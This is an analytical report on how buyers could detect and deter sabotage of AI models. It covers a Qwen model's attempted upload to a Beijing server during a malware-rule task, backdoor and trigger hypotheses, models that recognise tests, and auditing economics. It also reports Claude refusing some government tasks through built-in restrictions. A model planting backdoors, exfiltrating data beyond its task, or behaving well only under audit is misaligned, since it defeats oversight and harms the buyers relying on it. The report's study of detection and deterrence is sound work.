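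It is less certain that political training caused the gaps. Any substantial change to the weights might affect how a model responds to a customer's name, so Hirundo would need to compare its model with a copy altered just as much for a non-political reason. Even if political training was the cause, a saboteur could have planted the behaviour during that training. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration and benefits if buyers believe it works.

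### The attempted upload to Beijing

The Canadian AI company Cohere found a different kind of suspicious behaviour. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes how a new Qwen model in a closed test environment tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

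Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was supposed to write a rule for detecting malware that attackers download with curl, a common file-transfer program. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model instead looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and used curl to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

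Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere repeated the task. Cohere calculated that a company whose agents took ten million steps a week could still see up to 100 such calls.

To investigate, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own record and an unfinished command, then let it continue hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model tried to reach an internal address where cloud servers can get their login credentials. The most common upload address it produced was an Alibaba Cloud host. But the method itself makes a model more likely to attempt network activity. Adding one more piece of the record raised the share of continuations with a web address from 4% to 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere replied to critics that the original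 attempt had happened without any such help.

Three days after Cohere's report, the security company Check Point published its own replays in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Check Point cut the recorded command off just before the destination and let the model finish it 64 times. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid.

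The 64 replays produced 52 different destinations, so no single one can have appeared more than 13 times. A backdoor built to send data to one server should have produced the same address much more often, because the replays preserved everything that led up to the upload. Check Point also found that swapping the names of two file-transfer programs earlier in the record changed how often the model later used curl. A confused agent's behaviour could plausibly depend on such a trivial detail, but a saboteur would want the behaviour to be reliable.

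The replays do not settle the matter because, as Wes points out, they start after the model has begun its command, so they cannot show how often or why it begins one. A less specific backdoor, which only made the model start uploading things, could also produce many different destinations, but it would be of little use to a saboteur because most of the data would never arrive. Reporters looked for the original storage address and found that it did not exist, though it may have existed at the time of the test.

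Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The company sells its own models to governments, and its report promotes them and asks governments to set rules on where models come from. Co-founder Ivan Zhang nevertheless told reporters that Cohere's own models also pick up strange habits in training. His statement is more credible than the rest of Cohere's commentary because it goes against the company's interest. Another co-founder, Nick Frosst, said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*), which goes much further than one recorded upload justifies.

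### Five explanations and how to separate them

Sabotage is one of at least five possible explanations for these results. A model trained to avoid political topics might work badly on related tasks without anyone having planned it. A model might also imitate its training data, so one that learned to upload files in practice environments on Alibaba's servers might occasionally do so elsewhere. A small change of wording might affect the model's work for reasons unrelated to politics. Finally, a tester who makes enough comparisons will find some gaps by chance.

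Each pair of explanations predicts different results in at least one test. None of the testers above ran the full set.

| Explanations | Test | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or political training | Compare a valuable but politically harmless customer, such as a US bank, with a sensitive customer of little value, such as a Tibetan cookery blog | Sabotage weakens code mainly for the bank, political training mainly for the blog |
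| Sabotage or imitation | Train another model on the same data, after checking the data for planted examples | Only imitation produces the same gap again |
| Sabotage or wording | Describe the same customer in many different ways | Sabotage usually makes the code worse, while wording effects go in both directions |
| Political training or imitation | Test the model before and after its political training | With imitation, the gap is there before |
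| Political training or wording | Name customers that are just as specific but not political, such as a Norwegian bakery chain | Only wording effects produce gaps |
| Imitation or wording | Test phrases that appear beside poor code in the training data, and phrases that don't | Imitation weakens code only for the first group |
| Chance or any of the others | Repeat the same comparison with new samples | A chance result usually disappears |

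These tests are less conclusive when the saboteur expects them. For example, a trigger that depends on one exact phrase would look like ordinary sensitivity to wording. Outsiders also cannot run all of the tests. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, so only Alibaba can check whether its training data or practice environments taught the model to upload files.

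Booz Allen's phrases already mention a US bank and a power company, as well as Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong organisations. Booz Allen reports that subjects such as Taiwanese independence led to refusals or noticeably more vulnerable code, which is what political training would produce. However, its published scores cover only the federal agency. Scoring each customer separately would test, with little extra work, whether sabotage or political training better explains the results, provided there were enough programs for each customer.

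The explanation based on political training does not easily account for Kimi's results. According to Booz Allen's appendix, Kimi refused sensitive tasks as often as the other Chinese models, but its code did not get worse for the US agency. Political training therefore does not always weaken code, although the companies may have trained their models differently.

A MiniMax example suggests how the side effect might arise. When Booz Allen asked for air-defence software, the model quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning but still wrote the program, with six references to software components that did not exist. The conflict between the rule and the request may have caused these errors. The rule was about weapons rather than China, so a model from any country could have the same problem.

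Older evidence suggests that Qwen models are sensitive to wording. Willison (2024) describes tests by Leonard Lin in which Qwen 2 described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China when asked about its political status, but as a self-governed entity when asked only to tell him about Taiwan. The model also refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English on the same questions. These tests involved political answers rather than code, but they show how much one rewording can change a model's answer.

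When testers make many comparisons, chance could plausibly explain a significant difference. Suppose a tester compares code written for 26 customers with a neutral baseline, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each comparison then has a 2.5% chance of making an honest supplier's code look significantly worse. If the comparisons are independent, there is a 48% chance that this happens for at least one customer. Dividing the 5% threshold by 26 solves this problem, but the tester would then need about 810 programs per customer to detect a gap like CrowdStrike's, or about 22,000 programs in total, including the baseline.

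### Comparisons with models from other countries

A gap in a Chinese model is weak evidence about Chinese models in general unless testers look for similar gaps in models from other countries. Booz Allen tested only one American model, Claude, which was also one of the most capable available at the time. Claude's result could reflect its nationality, price, size or safety training. An American model with published weights and a similar size to Qwen3-Coder would have been a better comparison. Booz Allen also ran tasks with a Chinese government agency as the customer, but its published scores don't show whether Claude wrote worse code for that customer.

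Hirundo compared Qwen3-Coder only with an altered version of the same model. Cohere published no comparison, and Cornelißen notes that nobody has measured how models such as Llama or DeepSeek behave in the same environment. If another model tried such an upload an average of once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared models under more equal conditions, running three DeepSeek models and four American ones through the same tests. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Under a common trick for getting around safety training, this DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious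 requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST does not sell AI models, but it is part of a government that promotes American AI.

NIST found a weakness that anyone could detect by testing. Poor safety training is enough to explain the weakness, which would help every attacker equally. A buyer has good reason to avoid such a model for sensitive work, but the results are hardly evidence of sabotage.

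Selective publication makes the comparison even less fair. A security firm that finds no difference between customers has little to announce, so the published studies probably exaggerate how common these differences are. Testers could reduce this problem by registering their comparisons in advance and publishing every result.

### Who is responsible for an inherited behaviour

Even when a test result is clear, the company whose name is on the model may not have caused the behaviour. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco, which found that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a model depends on and the behaviour it inherited from them. Luria's examples of American products with such ancestors include the legal AI company Harvey's new model, which was built on Kimi, and Thomson Reuters' in-house model, which descends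 from Qwen.

Each alteration makes the cause harder to trace. Fine-tuning can weaken an inherited behaviour, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Some developers also merge several models by combining their weights, and a behaviour in the merged model may come from any of the source models or from the combination. If someone then renames the model, a buyer who reads about a problem in the original will not know that it also affects the renamed version.

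Within about two months of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's release, users had downloaded it more than three million times, and developers had published numerous compressed copies and programming versions, according to Cornelißen. If one of these versions tried to upload a customer's files, the customer would see the name of that version's publisher. Hirundo's altered version of Qwen3-Coder is also public. A buyer who distrusts Alibaba and switches to it has to trust Hirundo as well.

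When weights are published, an auditor can trace a behaviour back by running the same comparison on the product, the fine-tuned model and the base model, and finding the earliest version that has the gap. If the fine-tuned model has it and the base model doesn't, suspicion falls on the fine-tuner or its data. The auditor needs a copy of every version and enough samples to be sure that the gap is absent from the earlier ones. A hosted API makes this much harder, since its supplier may have replaced the earlier versions.

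This identifies only the stage at which the behaviour entered. The company responsible for that stage may have planted it, or may have unknowingly trained on material an outsider had tampered with.

### From observations to the inspection game

Tests of deployed models cannot reveal the sabotage rate, because successful sabotage stays hidden. Finding no sabotage is therefore only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose auditors examine 50 models and find nothing. If their tests detect 22% of sabotaged models, the AuditBench result for its hardest models, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of such models are sabotaged. If their tests detect only 5%, they cannot rule out, at the same confidence level, that every model is sabotaged.

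Observation is more informative about false alarms. Booz Allen's 27 phrases include a football fan site, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a local restaurant, none of which anyone is likely to sabotage. The share of such customers for whom a model's code appears significantly worse is an estimate of how often the method raises unjustified suspicion. Testers can also run the whole procedure on models they trained themselves and know to be honest.

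False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter sabotage. If a tester accuses a supplier whenever its code is significantly worse for at least one of 26 customers, the false-alarm rate α is about 0.48. In the running example, a supplier gains 10 from sabotage and loses 40 from any accusation, true or false. Auditing every model would then deter sabotage only if the audits caught at least 59% of it. Without false alarms, they would need to catch only 20%.

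An accusation may also harm a supplier before anyone knows whether it is true. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) appeared two days before Check Point published its replays, and the word "secretly" suggests an intention that nobody had established. An honest supplier whose model behaves oddly would suffer the same reputational damage as a saboteur.

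The upload incident also provides some evidence on the attribution probability t. Cohere knew which model it was running, had a full record of the model's actions and shared that record with other researchers, but it still could not establish intent. According to Bot Mutiny, one sceptic who examined the records found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

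To hold a saboteur responsible, a buyer may therefore have to identify the right supplier and also show that it acted deliberately. If the buyer has an 80% chance of identifying the supplier and a 25% chance of showing intent (invented figures), t is only 0.2. Under the earlier attribution formula, the deterrence threshold in the running example rises from 0.2 to 0.56, so audits that find half of all sabotage no longer deter it. A careful saboteur might choose to cause a small increase in ordinary programming errors because it would be especially hard to prove deliberate.

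A buyer can avoid having to prove intent by making suppliers liable for a model's harmful behaviour whatever its cause. A saboteur then cannot escape liability by calling the behaviour an accident. Honest suppliers would sometimes have to pay for real accidents, but unlike false alarms, these payments would give them a reason to test their models for unintended flaws before release.

Buyers can also limit what a model can do. Cornelißen recommends blocking all outgoing connections from AI agents except those a task needs, regardless of who built the model. This removes most of what a supplier could gain from an unauthorised upload, and the buyer does not have to prove anyone's intent. It does not protect against insecure code, which the buyer installs in its own systems.

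## Experiments with people and firms: whether inspection changes conduct

The theory assumes that suppliers and inspectors work out their best choices and anticipate each other's. No published experiment appears to have tested this assumption on AI suppliers, but researchers have tested it on people playing games for money, on taxpayers and on factories.

### Penalties in the laboratory

The paradox of penalties predicts that heavier punishment leads to fewer inspections and leaves the crime rate unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design to test this prediction. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the underlying mechanism, in which a change in one side's incentives affects only the other side's behaviour.

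*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes two experiments with a total of 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal, and the other half were inspectors. They kept these roles for 30 rounds but met different people in each. When a theft occurred, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check one potential thief and received 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the light penalty and the other with the heavy one.

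Thieves kept the 5 points even when caught, so theft yields no expected gain once the inspection rate reaches 5 divided by the penalty. The inspector breaks even when half of the potential thieves steal, whatever the penalty.

| Penalty | Predicted inspection rate | Predicted theft rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 83% | 50% | Less inspection and more theft than predicted |
| 25 points | 20% | 50% | More inspection and less theft than predicted |

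The heavier penalty reduced inspection, but by less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, although the theory predicts no reduction. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, the odds that a given person would steal fell by about 65%. Someone who stole in 60% of rounds under the light penalty would therefore steal in about 34% under the heavy one.

Rauhut and Junker compared these results with computer simulations of players who misjudge what others are doing or sometimes choose at random. They concluded that people do both, and that this is why punishment deters crime.

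Higher penalties would be more useful against AI suppliers if buyers, like these inspectors, cut back inspections by less than predicted. In the running example, doubling the supplier's loss from 40 to 80 should lead buyers to reduce their audit rate from 40% to 22%. If they reduce it only to 30%, the chance of exposure is 0.15, which is above the new deterrence threshold of 0.11, so the supplier would do better on average by not sabotaging.

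### Fines and bonuses

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and that bonuses increase them. The prediction about bonuses makes sense if the inspector has to pay them, because checking honest people then costs more. Suppose the buyer in the running example pays a bonus b to every supplier that passes an audit. The sabotage rate becomes

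s = (c + b)/(d(H + b)),

and a bonus of 5 raises it from 2% to about 11%. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues also studied a repeated game in which an employer could inspect an employee who might shirk. After seeing each round's results, the employer could reward or punish the employee. When employers could respond only after an inspection, rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well. When they could respond whether or not they had inspected, rewards worked better, and employers who had both options mostly used rewards.

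A buyer can reward a supplier by renewing its contract. But the employers in this game saw the results of each round, which presumably gave them a good idea of how the employee had behaved. A sabotaged model may give its buyer the same results as an unsabotaged one, and the buyer would then reward the supplier in either case.

### Announced tax audits in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested audits on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, before deciding what to declare, randomly chosen taxpayers from both groups learned that their chance of an audit was 0%, 50% or 100%. This comes close to the announced audit policy in the theory.

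*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that both past audits and the threat of future ones led people to declare more of the income that no one else reported to the tax authority. Declaring income is the conduct the authority wants to change, so the audits changed behaviour directly.

The amount of evasion depended mostly on whether anyone else reported the income. Taxpayers evaded tax on about 37% of income that only they reported, but on less than 1% of income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported. Self-reported income was only about 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion auditors detected. Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes evade little tax mainly because they have few opportunities, and less because they are unwilling to cheat.

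A buyer can check a reseller's AI model against a trusted copy of the weights or a stored set of reference answers, much as a tax authority checks a return against an employer's report. Hidden behaviour planted in training is more like self-reported income, because outsiders usually have no independent record of it.

### Auditors who pass polluting factories

In both the theory and the Danish experiment, auditors do their job properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied a system in which many did not. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Factories could choose auditors with a reputation for leniency, and paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit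 of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently invented some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

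Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. If they sometimes did, they found a smaller share of the real violations than the row shows.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
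| Within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that the auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The reform raised the detection rate, d in the inspection game, from about 0.35 to 0.86 without changing the instruments. If every factory is audited, the loss needed to deter a violation falls from 1.9 to 0.16 times the gain.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and bonuses as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that bonuses had an effect of their own.

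About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured the factories' pollution themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system than under the old one. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

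The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure notices and orders to cut off a factory's power made up fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but over 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Truthful audits therefore deterred factories that expected heavy penalties and made little difference to those that expected a warning letter, as the deterrence threshold predicts.

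### What an auditor has to lose

The auditor is a third player with its own reasons to cheat. Suppose careful work costs the auditor an extra k. Someone rechecks a share q of audits, and a recheck exposes careless work with probability d. If an exposed auditor loses D, careful work pays when

D > k/(qd).

Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing an audit properly cost a Gujarat auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings. If 20% of readings are rechecked and a recheck always exposes an invented reading, D has to exceed 130,000 rupees, or about three audits' pay. The bonus scheme could cost a careless auditor at most 17,500 rupees per audit, which is less than the auditor saved by inventing readings. Fear of losing future assignments may therefore have mattered more than the bonus. An audit team could handle up to 15 factories a year, so losing that work would easily cost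 more than 130,000 rupees.

Rechecks are less effective for AI audits because the second auditor may miss the sabotage too. At the 22.2% detection rate for AuditBench's hardest models, an auditor of a sabotaged model would have to risk losing about 23 times the extra cost of careful work, or about $2.3 million if that cost is $100,000. Auditors would need the same amount at stake if clients gave them test models with known sabotage. The client knows the right answer, but a careful auditor still fails 78% of the tests, so the client can't easily tell careful auditors from careless ones. Better auditing methods therefore give auditors a stronger reason to be careful and suppliers a stronger reason to be honest.

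### Bounties and payments that can be withdrawn

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a government that wants auditors to invest in better methods for auditing AI companies but cannot see which auditors have done so. In the model, a careful auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time, and a superficial one never does. Careful auditing costs the auditor 1 unit more than it earns from clients, while superficial auditing breaks even. Companies know how good their auditor is before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

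The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or pay every auditor and take the money back from those who let an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call these "Adversarial" and "Vigilant" incentives. The table shows the auditor's profit when the bounty or payment is 1.2, the value they use in their main simulations.

| What companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, superficial auditor | Withdrawable payment, careful auditor | Withdrawable payment, superficial auditor |
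|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When companies adapt to the auditor, a careful auditor never catches anyone and so never earns a bounty. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, auditors stopped investing and companies remained unsafe, even when the bounty was raised. The withdrawable payment rewards a careful auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour, and it only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. With this payment, many of the simulated auditors became careful when the danger was serious enough to justify slowing companies down.

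Some auditors remained superficial, probably because superficial work earns 1.2 and careful work only 0.2 when all companies are safe regardless of the auditor (last row of the table). Auditors then become careless and unsafe companies can return, much as buyers in the basic game stop auditing once they trust their suppliers. The benefit was also weaker when the AI market had only about ten companies.

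Bounties do better in the basic inspection game, where a bonus of 200 for each find brought the sabotage rate down to 1%. Suppliers in that game cannot see whether an audit will take place, so some risk sabotage and auditors have something to find. Bounties for AI audits are therefore more promising if the supplier cannot tell how thorough an audit will be, or if auditors can also earn bounties on test models.

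*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes a related problem for an authority that sees only how many offenders its inspector catches. An auditor who reports two sabotaged models in a hundred may have found the only two, or may have missed another eighteen. If several levels of effort produce the same number of catches, the authority can get the inspector to exert only the lowest of them.

Auditors also need a reason not to accuse honest suppliers, but this can discourage them from auditing at all. In the simplest model by Agarwal and colleagues, the equilibrium share of honest behaviour is

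(reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

With a reward of 200 and an audit cost of 1, the share is 99.5% if there is no penalty for false alarms. A penalty of 20 lowers it to about 90%. The simplest auditor incurs this penalty whenever it audits an honest answer, so the penalty would lower the share less for an auditor that rarely raises false alarms.

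### Does Gujarat support the proposal?

The Gujarat reform resembled a withdrawable payment more than a bounty. Auditors received their fee whether or not they found a violation, and from the second year they earned less if the engineers' readings contradicted theirs. Reporting became much more truthful, and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution. The experiment therefore gives some support to Bova and colleagues' proposal, but it did not test bounties, so it cannot show which incentive works better.

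In Gujarat, auditors had a financial reason to give factories the results they wanted. Bova and colleagues' model does not include this incentive, because an auditor's income from clients depends on the quality of its work but not on its verdict. If an AI supplier can choose its auditor and offer repeat business for a favourable report, the government's payment has to outweigh that business too. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally largely removes the problem.

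The government in the model also has to find out when an auditor has missed something. The Gujarat regulator could measure the pollution again, but well-hidden sabotage may never be found. If the government discovered a superficial auditor's mistake only 5% of the time, the payment would have to exceed 20 times the extra cost of careful work, rather than just cover it.

### From taxpayers and factories to AI suppliers

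The evidence on auditors probably carries over to AI better than the evidence on offenders. An audit firm is usually an ordinary company that decides many times a year how carefully to work. If it depends on AI suppliers for business, it has the same reason to be lenient as one that depends on factories, because it fears losing clients. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a clean report from an auditor the supplier chose and paid, unless someone independent rechecks the auditor's work.

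Rechecks do not stop a supplier from preparing for an audit. Factories in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters on those days, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions during official tests. Duflo and colleagues could still detect changes in pollution with a separate survey months later, but a sabotaged model that recognises tests might also behave well in a later survey.

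AI suppliers may not respond to penalties as thieves did in the laboratory. Those participants made 30 choices, saw the result of each and had only a few euros at stake. A supplier might consider sabotage once, with millions of dollars at stake and no chance to learn from earlier attempts. If penalties work because people reason imperfectly about their opponents, as Rauhut and Junker argue, then penalties may work less well against an intelligence agency that employs analysts to predict when buyers will relax their audits.

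The Danish and Gujarat experiments also covered common offences with mostly modest gains. Sabotage of an AI model may be rare, very damaging and ordered by a state. The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging about large violations, since the factories that risked the harshest penalties responded most. But those penalties fell on the factories themselves, and the threat was believable because about 10% of them had lost their power or water supply at least once in the year before the study. If a government orders sabotage and covers the supplier's losses, a foreign regulator may have no power to punish the people who gave the order.

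An experiment on sabotage itself would also need far more data. Suppose a new audit policy cuts the sabotage rate from 2% to 1%. Researchers who could identify every sabotaged model would need about 2,300 models under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. If they found only 22.2% of the sabotaged models, they would need about 10,600 under each policy.

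## Case records and laws: what a caught or suspected supplier loses

No developer appears to have been penalized for proven sabotage of an AI model. The best evidence on L, the supplier's loss if caught, therefore comes from other industries and from technology suppliers that governments have excluded on suspicion.

### Volkswagen

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The car used its full emissions controls only when these readings matched the test procedure. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

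In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment that measured their emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid about $50,000 for the study and was not looking for fraud. The two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit by between 5 and 35 times, depending on the car and the route, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. After the results were published in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. The deception had lasted about seven years, including 16 months after the results were published.

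Volkswagen said its diesel emissions scandal had cost it €31.3 billion by 2020, including fines, buybacks, compensation and legal fees. In the United States, it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. German prosecutors fined it a further €1 billion in 2018, of which €5 million was punishment, the legal maximum, and €995 million was meant to recover what Volkswagen had gained.

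Suppose Volkswagen's managers had expected to gain €995 million from cheating and to pay €31.3 billion if caught. Cheating would have been worthwhile only if they thought the chance of exposure was below 3.2% over the seven years, or less than half a percent a year.

They may instead have expected a much smaller loss. In 2014, Hyundai and Kia paid a civil penalty of $100 million for overstating fuel economy, the largest at the time under the US Clean Air Act, and Volkswagen later cited that case in its defence against shareholders. A company that expects to pay $100 million and keep a gain of nearly €1 billion will cheat even if it is certain to be caught. Deterrence depends on the loss a supplier expects, so a penalty nobody foresaw can deter only later cheating.

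The people who made the decision also risked different losses than the company did. US courts sentenced one Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years, while shareholders bore most of the €31.3 billion cost.

Buyers of AI models can copy the on-road test of Volkswagen's cars by sending disguised questions from an ordinary account, but they are unlikely to get equally good results for $50,000. Volkswagen's software cheated whenever the car was not under test, so almost any drive would reveal it. A model with a rare trigger behaves well on almost every request, so most disguised questions would not reveal the sabotage.

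### Huawei's inspection centre

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, accepted much closer inspection than any AI developer has. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, where engineers with British security clearance examined the source code of its network equipment. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, which cost about £6 million a year if it had 40 staff at £150,000 each (a rough guess).

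Every year from 2014, an oversight board led by a senior British intelligence official reported on the centre's work. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories they audited hid most violations. Huawei's money did not lead to similar concealment, probably because the company could not choose the board or its verdict.

In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the centre had dealt with the risks to national security. One reason was that the engineers could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. A buyer of an AI model has the same problem if an auditor examines one set of weights and the API runs another.

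The board's 2019 report described very poor engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But code this poor has many places to hide a backdoor, and a supplier could explain away any single flaw as another mistake.

In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove any already installed by the end of 2027. Nobody had proved that Huawei had planted a backdoor. The National Cyber Security Centre judged that it could no longer vouch for future Huawei products after new American sanctions cut the company off from chips made with US technology. The government expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G network by two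 to three years.

Huawei paid for ten years of inspection and then lost the market for a reason unrelated to the inspectors' findings. Another supplier might conclude that opening its code does little to protect its business. But without the inspection centre, Britain might have excluded Huawei years earlier.

### US powers to exclude a supplier

Two American statutes let officials exclude a technology supplier because of "supply chain risk". Both cover what might happen, so neither requires proof that the supplier has done anything wrong. The wording comes from two rulings on the AI company Anthropic: *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

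| | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of an agency | The Secretary of Defense |
| Systems covered | The agency's information technology | National security systems |
| Whose sabotage counts | "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data" | "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" |
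| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning | To the supplier beforehand, unless national security makes the matter urgent | To committees of Congress |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Exclusion upheld, 25 September 2026 | Exclusion unlawful, 27 August 2026 |

Both definitions also cover manipulation at any stage from design to maintenance, so they are broad enough to include a trigger planted in training, a poisoned update or a tampered copy.

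### The exclusion of Anthropic

In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked the company to permit all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

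On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Formal letters followed within days.

The department first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation, but later dropped this argument. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The department then argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

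Judge Rita Lin rejected this too. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also held that the department had no concrete reason to expect sabotage, and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713, by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority saw the exclusion as a response to Anthropic refusing an essential contract term, not to its views on AI regulation.

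The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about whether an openly declared restriction is the kind of risk these laws address. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words show that Congress had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, defends the exclusion, arguing that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

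Thayer's argument is about reliability. A buyer can have good reason to drop a supplier whose product might refuse a task, but a refusal the supplier announced is not a hidden behaviour. Excluding suppliers for announced restrictions does little to deter hidden ones, and it may lead suppliers to disclose less about what they have built in.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 exclusion still stood on that date.

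### What the exclusion cost

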